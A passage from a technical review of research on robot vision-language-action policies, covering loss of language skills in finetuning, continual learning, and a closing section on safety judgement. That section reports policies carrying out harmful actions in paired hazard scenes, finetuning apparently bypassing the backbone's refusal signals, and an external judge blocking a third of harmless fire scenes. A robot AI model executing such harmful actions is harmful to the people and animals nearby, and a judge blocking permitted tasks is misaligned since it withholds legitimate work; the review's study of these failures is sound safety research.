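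The jump from 9% to 42% is more relevant to what finetuning destroys, because the pretrained model kept much that was useful to the robot even with no remedy. A policy can therefore score near zero on written questions and still use visual and factual knowledge to guide its movements.

Co-training doesn't always protect question answering. π0.5 was trained on web data as well as demonstrations, yet Hancock and colleagues found that it scored only 10.0% on TextVQA and 24.0% on MMMU. MolmoAct, another co-trained policy, scored 57.5% on TextVQA but 2.0% on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Guessing would again have scored much higher, so MolmoAct had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Hancock and colleagues add that finding a good ratio of web to robot data takes many expensive training runs.

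### Keeping action gradients out of the backbone

π0.5 acquired its action decoder late in training, when its developers attached a new network with random weights. Physical Intelligence calls this network an action expert. It makes a policy much faster: π0, which has one, can update its movements about 10 times a second, compared with 1.3 times for a policy that writes actions token by token. Driess and colleagues suspected that the new network was also a source of damage. In ordinary training, the error in the robot's movements passes back through the action expert into the language backbone. At first the expert's weights are random, so the backbone receives instructions to change that have little to do with the task.

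Their method, knowledge insulation, trains both parts at once with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}) + \lVert \omega - a - f(a^\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term trains the backbone to predict tokens $y_j$, which represent ordinary text and a compressed version of the movements. The second trains the action expert $f$. If $a$ is a recorded movement and $\omega$ is random noise, then $a^\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\omega$ is a blend of the two, from which the expert learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$. The expert takes the backbone's internal features as input, but the second term does not change the backbone's weights, so the backbone learns about movement through the tokens.

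Blocking these gradients made robots follow instructions better than π0 did. Adding web data also helped, even when the gradients could still reach the backbone, and especially when the robot had to handle unfamiliar objects. Training was also faster, and on a table-clearing task π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance. The advantage was less clear on DROID, a public set of real-robot tasks, where the policy trained with blocked gradients scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

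π0-FAST gives the best clue about where the damage to instruction following comes from. It has no action expert, and Driess and colleagues trained it on robot data alone, yet it followed instructions well. Robot data on their own had evidently not destroyed the ability. The likelier culprit was the gradient from the untrained network.

But π0-FAST is also the kind of policy that answered only 9.9% of VQAv2 questions in Aissi and colleagues' tests. The two teams may have used differently trained copies, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a policy can understand an instruction well enough to act on it while being almost unable to answer a question in words, so a test of one ability can't replace a test of the other.

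Freezing the backbone would protect everything in it, but Driess and colleagues' frozen version scored 0%. PaliGemma had never been trained on robot data, and its features alone weren't enough to control an arm, so the backbone has to change somewhat. Driess and colleagues' method reduced neglect but didn't eliminate it. They suspect the remaining cases come from correlations in the demonstrations, the problem Xu and colleagues describe.

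### Writing actions as words

Hancock and colleagues changed the data instead. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 rewrite robot demonstrations as three layers of text: a subtask, such as moving to an object; a rough plan, such as moving down and slightly forward; and the distances to move, in ordinary digits. They then finetuned Gemma 3 12B on this text with LoRA and called the result VLM2VLA. Because the new data looked more like what Gemma already wrote, they expected small changes to the weights to be enough.

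To test the role of language, they trained a second version in the same way on the same data, except that it wrote each digit with one of Gemma's ten least likely tokens:

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | VLM2VLA | Version with rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| MMStar | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

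VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on every test. The version with rare tokens kept nearly as much on every test except ChartQA, so LoRA must have provided most of the protection, as Hancock and colleagues acknowledge. The rare-token version may have done worse on ChartQA because many chart questions require numbers and it had just learned to write digits differently.

The two versions differed much more when they controlled a robot. Hancock and colleagues ran over 800 trials with a real arm in a toy kitchen, including tasks that needed knowledge absent from the demonstrations. In the hardest, the robot had to pick up whatever lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with rare tokens in 30%, a gap that chance would seldom produce. The version with rare tokens also struggled with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin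 and Hindi. It could still answer questions about pictures but often failed to use that knowledge when choosing a movement. Good scores on such questions are therefore not enough to show that a robot will benefit from its backbone's knowledge.

OpenVLA was better than VLM2VLA at the simplest tasks, such as picking up a carrot, and worse at the unfamiliar ones. This comparison is harder to interpret because VLM2VLA started from a larger and newer model and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide after each movement whether to try again. VLM2VLA also took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of actions and could not rotate the gripper, so writing actions as words may not suit work that needs speed or dexterity.

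### Letting some parts move more than others

A policy's vision encoder can suffer as well as its language. OpenVLA's includes DINOv2, a network that originally represented depth in detail. After robot training, depth maps made from its features were blurred and nearly uniform, according to earlier work described by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS* (a different team from the makers of SelfAug). To find out which parts of a model should stay as they were, they froze different parts during robot training. They used one small policy on SimplerEnv and another on LIBERO, both simulated benchmarks, and measured success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks:

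| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83.0% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89.0% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP, the other vision encoder | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73.0% | 1.0% |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92.0% | 2.3% |
| Early language layers | 0.0% | 2.2% | 91.0% | 4.5% |
| All language layers | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

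Freezing all the language layers badly hurt both policies, so those layers have to change for a robot to act. Freezing DINOv2 helped in every column, which suggests that robot training had been damaging useful vision. The effect of freezing only the early language layers is harder to interpret, because it ruined one policy and slightly improved the other.

MAPS replaces freezing with a pull towards the starting weights that varies by module. After an ordinary training step gives new weights $\tilde\theta$, it sets

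$$\theta = \tilde\theta - \lambda_k r\,(\tilde\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and $r$ is the fraction of the current distance from them that the latest step added. If a step increases the distance from 1.00 to 1.25, then $r = 0.2$, and $\lambda_k = 1$ brings the distance back to 1.00. The strength $\lambda_k$ is greatest for DINOv2, smaller for SigLIP and zero for the language layers. The pull applies only at steps where the gradient of the robot task also points back towards the starting weights.

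On SimplerEnv, MAPS raised the small policy's success on unfamiliar tasks from 8.9% to 35.8%, but freezing DINOv2 was enough to reach 33.6%. Another policy improved from 8.7% to 17.1%, and a third from 32.9% to 34.4%. On LIBERO's unfamiliar tasks, no policy succeeded more than 7% of the time, with or without MAPS.

The best results came from a real robot arm trained on 600 demonstrations. MAPS raised success with changed objects or layouts from 9 of 40 trials to 21, and success on the original tasks from 16 of 40 to 29. Since the original tasks improved about as much, MAPS may have helped mainly by keeping the policy from memorising a small dataset, which is how Huang and colleagues explain the gain on those tasks. They measured only robot success. MAPS does not restrain the language layers, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve a model's ability to answer questions.

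### Merging the original weights back in

Aissi and colleagues tried to restore the language ability that a model loses in robot training. Ordinary merging, which interpolates between the weights of the original and finetuned models, did not work. A model 30% of the way from PaliGemma to π0-FAST scored 32.4% on VQAv2 but never completed a LIBERO task. A model 90% of the way scored only 9.0% on VQAv2 and succeeded in 12% of LIBERO trials on average. Language models often keep most of a new skill after ordinary merging, but robot control seems to be lost far more easily.

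The method that worked splits the change in each weight matrix into patterns, as DG-Hard does, but gives every pattern a coefficient between 0 (delete it) and 1 (keep it in full). Aissi and colleagues chose these coefficients by training on 5,000 captions written by PaliGemma and 5,000 actions produced by the robot policy, which took about three hours on one graphics processor. All other weights stayed fixed. The table averages three groups of tasks on LIBERO and three kitchen tasks on RoboCasa, a harder simulation:

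| Model | VQAv2 | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% | 51.3% |
| π0.5, merged | 48.7% | 90.2% | 45.0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| π0-FAST, merged | 28.9% | 71.4% | 65.0% |

The merged π0.5 regained almost 90% of the lost VQAv2 score. This shows that a network of the same size can hold both skills, so π0.5 didn't have to lose its language ability to learn to act. It doesn't prove that the finetuned model had retained that ability, because merging, like DG-Hard, uses the starting weights.

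The learned coefficients also suggest that the damage lies in the largest changes. In π0.5, they averaged zero for the 200 strongest patterns in each matrix and rose to about 0.8 for much weaker ones. The merged model could still control the robot without those largest changes. Palit and colleagues' edit similarly restored old facts by removing the largest pattern. DG-Hard's rule of deleting weak patterns would probably ruin a policy like this one.

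Strong patterns are still of some use for action, though. When Aissi and colleagues limited the method to the 256 strongest, it reached 64% on LIBERO, and it needed 1,024 to exceed 90%. They infer from this test that a few strong patterns account for the loss of language. The test is weak evidence for that, because leaving out patterns returns the model to PaliGemma, which had its language intact.

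Restoring language did not make the robots better at their tasks. Success on LIBERO stayed about level for π0.5 and fell by almost nine points for π0-FAST, and both did worse on RoboCasa. These tasks may not reveal a benefit, since the coefficients were tuned on LIBERO data and a policy that can already do a task has little use for wider knowledge. Hancock and colleagues' multilingual instructions would be a better test, but Aissi and colleagues did not try their merged models on unfamiliar tasks or on a real robot.

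## Robot experiments: learning one task after another

Many robot policies need new skills after their initial training, but each round of finetuning can displace the old ones. To measure this, researchers finetune one policy on a series of tasks and keep testing it on the earlier ones. Three 2026 studies that did this seem to disagree. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported almost no forgetting in simulation. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that plain finetuning destroyed most earlier skills on real robot arms. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) found that plain finetuning caused hardly any forgetting.

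Differences in training method explain most of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues replayed old data, and Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Whenever any of the three teams used supervised finetuning on new data alone, the policy lost most of what it had learned.

### Negative backward transfer

The usual measure of loss over a series of tasks is negative backward transfer (NBT). Let $S_k(t)$ be the success rate on task $k$ once the policy has trained on tasks 1 to $t$. For a series of $K$ tasks, Liu and colleagues calculate

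$$\mathrm{NBT}_k = S_k(k) - \frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{t=k+1}^{K} S_k(t)$$

and average the result over all the tasks. The last task counts as zero because nothing follows it. Suppose a robot learns three tasks with these success rates:

| | After learning A | After learning B | After learning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Task B | – | 80% | 60% |
| Task C | – | – | 85% |

Success on A is 30 points lower at one later test and 60 points lower at the other, an average drop of 45. Success on B drops by 20 points. NBT is therefore (0.45 + 0.20 + 0)/3, or about 0.22. A negative value would mean that old skills had improved.

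Hu and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different quantity. They measure it only at the end of the series and leave out the last task, which gives (60 + 20)/2 = 40 points. Zhu and colleagues do the same but reverse the sign and call the result backward transfer, so their figure would be −40. All of these measures can give a good score to a policy that never learns a task, because it has no performance on that task to lose.

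### Replay in simulation

LIBERO has four sets of ten simulated tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different grocery item in a basket each time. LIBERO-10 is more varied, with longer jobs such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Liu and colleagues finetuned π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, each with about 3 billion weights, on the tasks of one set in turn. For replay, they stored 1,000 moments from each earlier task (images with the matching action), up to a fifth of its data, and drew half of the new training examples from this store. These are the NBT scores:

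| Policy and method | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| π0, new data only | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| π0, elastic weight consolidation | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| π0, replay | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| GR00T, new data only | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GR00T, elastic weight consolidation | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GR00T, replay | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The "surprising resistance" in the title therefore refers to policies trained with replay. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, helped as little with robot policies as it had with language models.

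What did surprise Liu and colleagues was how little old data the large policies needed. They compared them with small policies of 15 to 26 million weights, which had no robot pretraining. Averaged over the three LIBERO sets other than LIBERO-10, NBT was:

| Moments stored per task | π0 | GR00T | Small transformer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about 0.2%) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 100 (about 2%) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
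| 1,000 (about 20%) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The paper's claim that 2% is often enough for zero forgetting overstates its results. Of the eight scores for π0 and GR00T at that size, only π0's 0.04 on LIBERO-Object had a margin of error that included zero. GR00T still had an NBT of 0.53 on LIBERO-10.

To find out whether pretraining explains the difference, they also trained π0's network from scratch and from PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on. With 1,000 stored moments per task, neither version forgot much, but the version trained from scratch succeeded at only 66% of tasks when it had just learned them, compared with 90% for the version built on PaliGemma. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones forgot less, with NBT falling from 0.11 in the smallest to about −0.05 in the largest. Pretraining mainly helped the policy learn new tasks and need fewer stored moments.

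### Which part forgot, and how fast it recovered

Liu and colleagues then cut π0's store to 10 moments per task so that it would forget. They saved copies of the model before and after each new task, and built hybrids with the backbone from one copy and the action expert from the other. A hybrid with the newer backbone did worse on the old task than one with the newer action expert. The researchers conclude that most of the forgetting happens in the backbone.

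Their training settings may have produced this result. In π0, they trained every weight of the vision encoder, which counts as part of the backbone, but used LoRA on the language layers and the action expert. In GR00T, they froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the action decoder. Without replay, GR00T still forgot at least as badly as π0, and all of its forgetting must have come from changes to the decoder. A robot can therefore lose skills even when freezing the backbone preserves everything stored there.

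π0 relearned lost skills quickly. When it was retrained on an old task, starting with the backbone it had after learning the next task, it regained its earlier best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. The small transformer policy needed 1.4 to 1.9 times the original steps on three of the LIBERO sets and a third of the original steps on the other. Liu and colleagues infer that π0 had retained knowledge of the old tasks.

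π0 probably kept some knowledge of a lost task, but the experiment doesn't control for how quickly it would have learned the task anyway. By the time π0 returned to that task, it had also practised others, and learning to pick up milk helps with picking up ketchup. A better comparison would be a policy that had learned every task in the series except the lost one. If that policy needed far more steps than π0 to learn it, the difference would have to come from surviving knowledge.

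### Replay on real arms

Zhu and colleagues used two real robot arms and π0.5, and trained all of its 2.7 billion weights. They recorded 500 demonstrations for each of five one-armed tasks and 300 for each of five two-armed tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for each completed step. The one-armed results at the end of the series were:

| Training | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
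|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| All tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| One after another | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| One after another, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

Backward transfer was −81.0 without replay and +1.5 with it. The two-armed tasks showed a similar difference, with average scores of 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it. Partial credit may even make the scores understate the damage. A gripper that only moves to within three centimetres of the bowl earns 25 points, so a policy could score 20 without ever stacking the bowls.

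Replay also beat training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues think the tasks interfere with each other when a policy learns them all at once. In the one-armed series, however, most of the gap came from the button-pressing task. Without it, the averages are 96.5 for replay and 94.9 for joint training. The advantage was more consistent with two arms, where replay was better on every task, but each figure comes from a single training run.

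The store could be very small. Its capacity was a percentage of one task's demonstrations, shared among all the earlier tasks. Backward transfer was +1.5 at 20% and still +0.25 at 2%. Under the rule in the paper's appendix, a 2% store holds two demonstrations of each earlier task by the time the robot learns the fifth. At 0.2%, the store held one demonstration per task, and backward transfer was −8.95, a small loss compared with −81.0. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who stored isolated moments rather than whole demonstrations. The cameras recorded 30 images a second, so a ten-second demonstration contains 300 moments in order.

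The share of training steps that replay old data also matters. Backward transfer was −21.1 with replay in 5% of steps, +1.5 at 20% and +8.7 at 50%, but at 50% the robot was worse at learning new tasks. Some of the apparent gain may have come from tasks that the robot learned badly at first and improved on later through replay. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a policy finetuned on demonstrations of how to recover in situations where it was uncertain. Training on these recoveries alone caused catastrophic forgetting, while replay and elastic weight consolidation each compromised between learning the recoveries and keeping old behaviour.

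When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks in a series of ten, 20% replay no longer worked. The two-armed skills deteriorated badly during one-armed training, probably because that training taught the policy to keep the other arm still. They raised the share to 30% and drew two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones. Average backward transfer was then −2.7.

### Reinforcement learning with LoRA

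Hu and colleagues used LoRA and GRPO to train OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at a time, on five LIBERO tasks in turn, without replaying data from earlier tasks. The policy made 5,120 or 10,240 simulated attempts at each task and was rewarded only for success. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, which involve moving a bowl to a plate from different places, average success rose from 56.9% to 81.2%, and forgetting was 0.3 points by their end-of-series measure. Success on five similar tasks that the policy never trained on rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points with other policies, simulators and task orders.

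Adding protection against forgetting mostly hindered training. Elastic weight consolidation lowered the final success rate to 66.1%, and replaying expert demonstrations gave 80.2%, no better than finetuning without added protection.

To see why the policy forgot so little, Hu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time:

| Training on LIBERO-Spatial | Final success | Forgetting, in points | Success on untrained tasks |
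|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0% |
| Small policy (12 million weights) | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0% |

The supervised result is clear evidence that the policy learned the first four tasks well and then forgot them. Given the averages, its success rate just after learning each of these tasks must have averaged at least 91%. Shenfeld and colleagues' OpenVLA experiment showed the same contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning.

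The run without LoRA is much harder to interpret because the policy wasn't learning the tasks. By similar arithmetic, its success rate just after training on each of the first four tasks averaged at most 50%, below the 56.9% it started with across the whole set. Hu and colleagues had kept the learning rate they used for LoRA, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full finetuning does. The updates were probably far too large, so the result doesn't show that LoRA is necessary.

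The small policy's forgetting of 11.4 points looks mild only because it had so little left to forget. It began with 66.8% success after supervised training on 30 demonstrations. By the time it reached each later task, reinforcement learning had already cut its success on that task by an average of 63 points. The forgetting measure misses this earlier loss because it includes only losses after each task's own training.

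Hu and colleagues explain the advantage of the large policy with the curvature estimate. For a new task with gradient $g$, they calculated

$$E = \frac{g^\top F g}{g^\top g}$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for the old tasks. A low value means that the new task pushes mainly on weights to which the old tasks are insensitive. It was 0.02 for the large policy and 0.16 for the small one. They suggest that a network with billions of weights has so many directions available that a new task will seldom hit the important ones.

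The numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Hu and colleagues compared the networks using only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix, divided by its largest entry. If a single weight in the large network were exceptionally sensitive, dividing by its entry would make all the other weights look insensitive. Size alone can't prevent forgetting in any case, since large policies in all three studies forgot badly under supervised finetuning.

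At a LoRA rank of 512, the updates had an average rank of 303 per layer, close to the 325 of full finetuning, but forgetting was only 0.6 points. LoRA therefore does not need a low rank to protect old skills. Hu and colleagues point out that full finetuning concentrated very high-rank changes in a few layers, whereas LoRA spread its changes more evenly. But the full update was also about ten times as large by their measure (4.31 against 0.42), which may be enough to explain the difference in forgetting. Full finetuning at a lower learning rate would help to separate these two explanations.

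The near-zero forgetting should also be read with caution because the policy was improving skills it partly had, whereas Zhu and colleagues' robot was learning new ones. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers had trained the policy on demonstrations from the same benchmark, and they chose tasks it could already do some of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success can't teach a task the policy never completes.

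### Simulation, pretraining overlap and the scaling of actions

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated studies make policies look more resistant to forgetting than they are, partly because simulated tasks are too alike. That may be true, but forgetting was also severe in simulation. Hu and colleagues' supervised policy lost 78.7 points on simulated tasks, and Zhu and colleagues' policy lost 81.0 on real one-armed tasks by the same end-of-series formula. The scoring and the policies differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a large difference between simulation and reality. Replay also worked on real arms, as it had in simulation. None of these studies tested the reinforcement learning result on a real robot, where 10,240 attempts at one minute each would take about a week without a break.

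Robot policies may have already learned the test tasks in pretraining, so what looks like retention during later training could come from that earlier learning. Liu and colleagues' version built directly on PaliGemma helps check this because it had no robot pretraining. With 1,000 stored moments per task, its average NBT was 0.02, so replay doesn't depend on overlap between the pretraining and test tasks. When the store held only 10 moments, the version with robot pretraining kept more than the others, and overlap might have helped in that case.

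The most technical objection concerns action normalisation, the scaling of movements before a policy learns them. Developers convert each component $a$ of a movement to a number that mostly lies between −1 and 1:

$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a-q_{0.01}}{q_{0.99}-q_{0.01}}-1$$

Here $q_{0.01}$ and $q_{0.99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that component in a reference dataset. Suppose they are −0.1 and 0.1 radians for one joint. A turn of 0.05 radians then becomes 0.5. If a later task has a range of −0.2 to 0.2, the same turn becomes 0.25. A robot that decoded 0.25 with the old range would turn by only 0.025 radians and miss the cup, even if the policy's weights were intact.

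According to Zhu and colleagues, Liu's and Hu's teams calculated the range from the whole series in advance, which a robot in use couldn't do because it doesn't know its future tasks. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, from largely the same team as Zhu's study, tested how much the choice matters. They trained π0.5 with replay on four real series, two one-armed and two two-armed, and changed only the normalisation:

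| Range used | Average final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own | 62.0 | −6.3 |
| The first task's, throughout | 77.0 | +0.4 |
| Each task's own in training, the first task's in testing | 25.9 | −1.4 |
| Recalculated at every stage | 59.0 | −22.7 |
| From eight recordings made beforehand | 95.3 | +0.1 |

Recalculating the range caused substantial losses despite replay, because the same number then stood for a different movement. Keeping the first task's range avoided this but made the outcome depend on the order of the tasks. Keeping that range produced the average of 97.2 in Zhu and colleagues' one-armed series, which began with stacking bowls. When the same five tasks began with pressing a button, the average fell to 45.7. The robot failed to learn the later tasks because many of their movements fell far outside the first task's narrow range. Backward transfer was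 still +0.1, so the lower average was not due to forgetting.

The eight recordings in the last row cover movements the arms might need, such as reaching and rotating, but none of the actual tasks. They worked in every series, with averages from 92.7 to 98.4. A robot can therefore have a stable range without information about later tasks, and knowing the range in advance is unlikely to be the main reason for the low forgetting in the simulated studies. Normalisation still makes comparisons between studies unreliable, and a robotics team that sees sudden forgetting should check the normalisation before concluding that changes to the weights caused it.

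### Averaging the weights of two robot policies

Aissi and colleagues used ordinary averaging to merge the original vision-language model into a robot policy, which ruined the robot's control. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* introduces RETAIN, which applies the same averaging to two policies that can both already act, one from before finetuning on a new skill and one from after. RETAIN can also include some of the original robot data in the finetuning, which usually improved the merged policy.

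The researchers taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard, from 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a drying rack, from 100. All the demonstrations for a skill came from a single setting. They then tested the arm in that setting, in unfamiliar scenes with different objects, backgrounds or camera angles, and on 44 trials of other tasks. With other finetuning methods, the arm succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in the familiar setting but only 30% to 50% on average in unfamiliar scenes. With RETAIN, it succeeded in unfamiliar scenes more than 60% of the time on plates and nearly 80% on the whiteboard. It also did about as well on the other tasks as it had before finetuning.

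Each test of the two new skills had only ten trials, with partial credit, so the percentages are uncertain. The researchers chose the balance between old and new weights using one unfamiliar scene and reported results on two others. This is fair, but it requires testing in an unfamiliar scene first. The gains were smaller in LIBERO, where the starting policy had learned from far less varied data. In a separate test on the plates task, merging helped more in unfamiliar scenes as the amount of robot pretraining grew. This suggests that merging carries over the generality of the starting policy, so it can help little when that policy is not very general.

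The researchers also varied the balance separately for the vision encoder, the language backbone and the action expert. In three LIBERO tasks, merging only the language backbone worked about as well as merging everything. On the task they examined most closely, the best policy had language weights 80% of the way from their original to their finetuned values, and fully finetuned weights elsewhere. MAPS does nearly the opposite, restraining the vision encoders and leaving the language layers free. Different starting points may explain this, because a language backbone has to change a great deal to control a robot for the first time but may need only a small adjustment if it already controls one well.

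RETAIN can also add skills in sequence, by merging after each one and training the next from the merged policy. The researchers tried this with the plates and then the whiteboard, and the merged policy did better on both tasks than one trained with old data but no merging.

When Hu and colleagues combined RETAIN with reinforcement learning, final success on LIBERO-Spatial was 66.0%, compared with 81.2% without merging, and forgetting was slightly higher, at 2.9 points. There was almost no damage for merging to undo, and a coefficient of 0.5 halved every useful update. The original RETAIN experiments in LIBERO kept 70% to 90% of the finetuned weights, so keeping more of each update might have reduced success less, although Hu and colleagues say they searched nearby settings. They did not test the trained tasks in altered scenes, where RETAIN had its largest advantage.

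### Old tasks in changed surroundings

Replay can preserve a skill only under the conditions it rehearses. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated Liu and colleagues' replay experiment with π0 and again found almost no forgetting. Then they tested the same old tasks with seven kinds of change, including new lighting, camera positions, object layouts and wording of the instructions:

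| LIBERO set | NBT, original conditions | NBT, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Object | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Goal | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

Success under changed conditions was already lower when π0 had just learned a task, and it often fell to nearly zero after π0 learned one or two more. The LIBERO-10 tasks are harder, so the smaller figure there probably reflects that π0 had less success to lose, rather than resilience. The stored examples all came from the original conditions, and they kept the policy competent there while its wider competence disappeared. The RETAIN paper had similarly reported that mixing in old data almost always helped with old tasks, but not always with unfamiliar versions of the new one.

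Hu and colleagues gave each task its own camera angle to make the series more varied. This differs from changing a task's camera angle after the policy has learned it, so their tests don't show whether reinforcement learning avoids this problem.

Ruiz and colleagues examined π0's internal features to find the cause. The features in the action expert had drifted most, while those from the vision encoder had drifted little. A linear probe that could read the positions of the gripper and the object in the original scenes failed in the changed ones, but a new probe trained on the changed scenes recovered much of the information. The features therefore still encoded the positions, but in a different form, and the researchers suggest that the policy could no longer read them. The probes can't confirm this, because a policy may also fail to use information that it can read.

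## Robot experiments: safety judgement in physical actions

Even a robot that keeps all its skills has to judge when not to use them. For example, handing a baby a knife takes the same movement as handing it a toy. Robot policies rarely refuse such harmful actions, even if their language backbone would refuse in words to help with them. This doesn't prove that finetuning destroyed a refusal the backbone once had.

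### Paired scenes in HazardArena

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of simulated scenes, or twins, that need the same movement but differ in danger. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The pairing helps to separate caution from clumsiness, since a robot that can't pick up a fork will never push one into a socket. They recorded three stages in each trial:

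- **Attempt**: the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object.
- **Commit**: the gripper or the object reaches a position from which the outcome is imminent, such as the space just around a socket.
- **Success**: the robot completes the task, which in a dangerous scene means that the harm has happened.

They finetuned four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of ten harmless tasks, then ran about 150 trials of each harmless task and 150 of its dangerous twin. Averaged over the ten tasks, the results were:

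| Policy | Commit, harmless | Commit, dangerous | Success, harmless | Success, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 53% | 44% | 25% | 22% |
| NORA | 68% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| π0 | 66% | 61% | 36% | 33% |

π0 completed dangerous tasks more often as it became more skilled. Early in finetuning, it never managed to put medicine or a battery into a drinking glass, but by the end it did so in 34% of trials. It failed at first because it lacked the skill, so the increase doesn't mean that it had once avoided dangerous actions.

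π0 succeeded slightly less often in the dangerous scenes, but this is not evidence of caution. When the task was to contaminate a dog's bowl, it succeeded less often than in the harmless version (29% against 36%) but committed more often (72% against 65%). The clearest exception was microwaving an egg, where π0 committed in 11% of dangerous trials and 35% of harmless ones. Caution could explain this difference, but so could unfamiliarity, because the demonstrations included only the harmless versions.

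The pattern also appeared on a real robot arm, in tests that used a soft mannequin in place of a baby and an unplugged power strip. π0 completed 46.0% of harmless tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) independently reported the same pattern in *Look Before You Jump In*. Finetuning π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA on demonstrations without hazards made all three better at safe tasks and more harmful in dangerous scenes.

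HazardArena then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects and returns to its resting position before the commit stage. π0's success rate on dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4% and its commit rate from 61% to 6%, while its success rate on harmless tasks stayed at 36%. On the real arm, the success rate on dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%.

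Most of the remaining failures were in pairs that look or sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The researchers conclude that the policy had partly learned surface patterns. The refusal demonstrations came from the same scenario templates as the tests, so the trial doesn't show whether π0 would refuse a kind of danger it had never been shown.

In another test, an external judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, could stop the robot after reading the instruction and looking at the scene. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. It also blocked a third of the harmless scenes in the fire category. It caught 92% of hazards from the text alone but only 24% from the image alone, so it depended heavily on the wording.

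### Lost, never extended or never present

*HazardArena* did not measure what the backbones refused before they learned to act. It shows that the policies lack safety judgement, but not that they lost it. Three histories would lead to the same result:

| History | Refuses in text before robot training | Refuses in text afterwards | Refuses dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lost | Yes | No | No |
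| Safety never extended to actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety never present | No | No | No |

The external judge recognised many of the hazards, so HazardArena suggests that action finetuning may suppress or bypass safety signals in the backbone. But the judge was a separate model about ten times the size of π0, so its results are weak evidence of which hazards π0's own backbone could recognise.

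No published study seems to have measured how often the same backbone refuses requests in text before and after robot training. Measuring this after training is hard because many policies can no longer answer questions in words. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, came closest by reading the models' activations instead. They followed two model families through training, one from Llama 2 to the vision-language model Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT, and the other from Gemma to PaliGemma to π0.5.

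The researchers attached reasons to five kitchen tasks. For example, a user might want the stove on before dinner or to burn a cat's paws. Some harmful instructions stated their purpose bluntly, and others only implied it. The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. The probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

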